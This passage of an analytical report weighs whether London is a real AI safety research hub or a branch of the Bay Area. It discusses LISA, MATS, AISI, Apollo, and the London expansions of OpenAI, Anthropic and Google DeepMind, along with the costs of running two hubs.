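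Most MATS mentors are based outside Britain. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing whose description was partly written by AI, mentions only "a few" mentors based in Britain, out of a planned 100. This partly reflects MATS's long history in Berkeley, so it understates how many people in London could supervise research. London probably has enough mentors for its present programmes, with supervisors at Google DeepMind, Apollo and AISI, but MATS would need to recruit more of them to run a main programme there as large as the one in Berkeley.

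Job advertisements are a poor guide to where senior posts are based. The analysis of 3,654 postings includes 349 leadership roles but doesn't give their locations, and 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* warns that employers often don't advertise for their most experienced hires. Headquarters are a better guide. A researcher can reach the top of Google DeepMind, AISI or GovAI while living in London, but that would be harder at Anthropic or OpenAI, where the most important decisions about safety are presumably made in San Francisco. BlueDot's leadership jobs have probably moved there too.

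According to MoneyWeek, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis made staying in London a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. Without that condition, DeepMind might have moved. His decision came nine years before LISA opened and probably did more than any office to keep senior AI researchers in the city.

### The AI companies' expansion in London

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. It had about 30 researchers there at the time and wouldn't say how many it would add, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI said its London staff would "own key components" of its research, including work on developing models safely. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the London team had already contributed to its coding product Codex and GPT-5.2 model, according to ITPro's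 *'A huge vote of confidence'*. Both are commercial products, so the new researchers may work mostly on making AI more capable.

OpenAI's new King's Cross office will have room for 544 people when it opens in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. OpenAI announced the office a week after pausing its main data centre project in Britain, so it seems more interested in London's researchers than in British data centres.

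Anthropic had already announced more than 100 new European jobs in sales, engineering, research and operations, mainly in Dublin and London, when it announced plans for a much larger London office in April 2026. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reported that the plans followed efforts by British officials to attract the company after its relations with the American government became tense. MoneyWeek describes the expansion as raising Anthropic's British headcount from 200 to 800, but 800 is the office's capacity.

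If safety researchers remained the same share of Anthropic's London staff, a full office would have up to 240 of them, twice as many people as LISA's building holds. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic is also expanding its commercial work. But even half that number would make Anthropic one of the largest employers of safety researchers in Britain.

Google DeepMind is much bigger than either, with around 2,000 people in Britain, according to City AM. It doesn't seem to publish how many of them work on safety. The three companies compete for many of the same people, which should raise pay and may make it harder for LISA's members to keep staff.

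### A real alternative or a branch of California

Someone can now take an introductory course, learn engineering at ARENA, write a first paper with LASR Labs and apply for jobs at AISI, Apollo or any of three leading AI companies without leaving London. Some of this was available before 2023, but AISI and Apollo didn't exist and LASR Labs hadn't run its first programme. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* calls London the largest AI safety hub outside the Bay Area. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* treats London as an established hub that newer ones might draw people away from, and says that the British and Californian movements already have distinct identities and priorities.

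The Bay Area has no equivalent of AISI, a large government research team in London that tests the leading companies' unreleased models. California's companies have to work with AISI if they want to show the British government that their models are safe.

Much of London's hub has Californian origins. MATS's two leaders co-founded LISA. Most fellows in the main MATS programme still start in Berkeley, and most of the charitable money comes from America. Some organizations that did well in London, including Apollo and BlueDot, have also chosen to grow in San Francisco.

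AISI announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, while it was also expanding its London headquarters. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said the new office would recruit from Silicon Valley and strengthen Britain's partnership with the United States, according to BusinessCloud. The government evidently believed that it couldn't hire everyone it wanted, or stay close enough to AI companies, from London alone.

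London looks most independent of the Bay Area in government evaluation and governance research, where AISI and GovAI have their own leadership and a reason to be near British ministers. In the part of the field that LISA serves, London looks more like a branch of the Bay Area. A small research group can have British staff and a British office but depend on an American funder and hope that an American company will use its results.

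### LISA and the other causes

LISA opened three months after the government created its AI taskforce, while AI companies were expanding and funders were making bigger grants for AI safety. 80,000 Hours advertised an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, although it was also getting better at finding them. If London had kept its 14% share, it would have gone from nine new jobs a month to 15 without any change in the field's geography.

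In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues gave the AI companies' offices and the government's interest as reasons for opening in London. LISA was therefore more a result of the city's growth in AI than a cause of it, and it can't explain the arrival of AISI or the companies.

LISA's own effect should be clearest among small organizations and programmes that could have gone elsewhere. The best example is Pivotal, which moved its fellowship from Switzerland partly because of LISA and because it wanted fellows to have more people in the field around them. ARENA and LASR Labs might have found other rooms in London, but probably with fewer safety researchers nearby.

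LISA's size limits how much of the change it can explain. If its 120 places were full and half the people in them would otherwise have left London or the field, LISA would account for 60 people, about as many safety researchers as Anthropic has in London. That would be a good return on LISA's budget, but a minority of the city's growth. People who pass through LISA's programmes could add more over time, provided they take jobs that equally good candidates in London wouldn't have filled.

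### What two hubs cost

London is usually eight hours ahead of California. A researcher who leaves the office at 6pm overlaps for one hour with a colleague in Berkeley who starts at 9am, so anyone working closely with the other hub has to work some evenings or early mornings. In the 2023 discussion, a member of the three-person team behind LessWrong guessed that working remotely would reduce their performance by 30% to 40% even if they only built ordinary website features. The loss would be greater for research, where people have to work out together what to do next. A team split between London and Berkeley would face much the same problem, as well as the time difference.

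The distance between London and the Bay Area matters less when each team stays in one city. Apollo's researchers don't need to talk to people in Berkeley every day to test a model. But teams in different cities have fewer chance meetings, which are supposed to be the main benefit of a hub. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* accepts that pulling people away from the established centres could do more harm than good for this reason. It also points out that running a hub well takes capable people who could be doing something else.

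Duplicated overheads are easier to estimate. LISA's basic budget of $1.22 million would have paid for about 12 researchers at $100,000 each. If a year of research is worth what it costs, LISA would be worth its budget if it kept 12 people a year in the field who would otherwise have left, or made all 120 people in its office about 10% more productive. This overstates the cost of a second hub, because those 120 people would need desks in Berkeley too, and Lightcone's office there was slightly more expensive. A second hub does duplicate managers, events staff and fundraising, which at LISA took a team of about five.

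The benefit is harder to quantify, but a few dozen good researchers who can't get an American visa or won't leave their families would be enough to justify an office of LISA's size. A second hub also protects the field against sudden changes in American immigration policy, and lets researchers work where fewer of their colleagues share the assumptions common in Berkeley. That second advantage would be greater if London's small organizations had more funders of their own.
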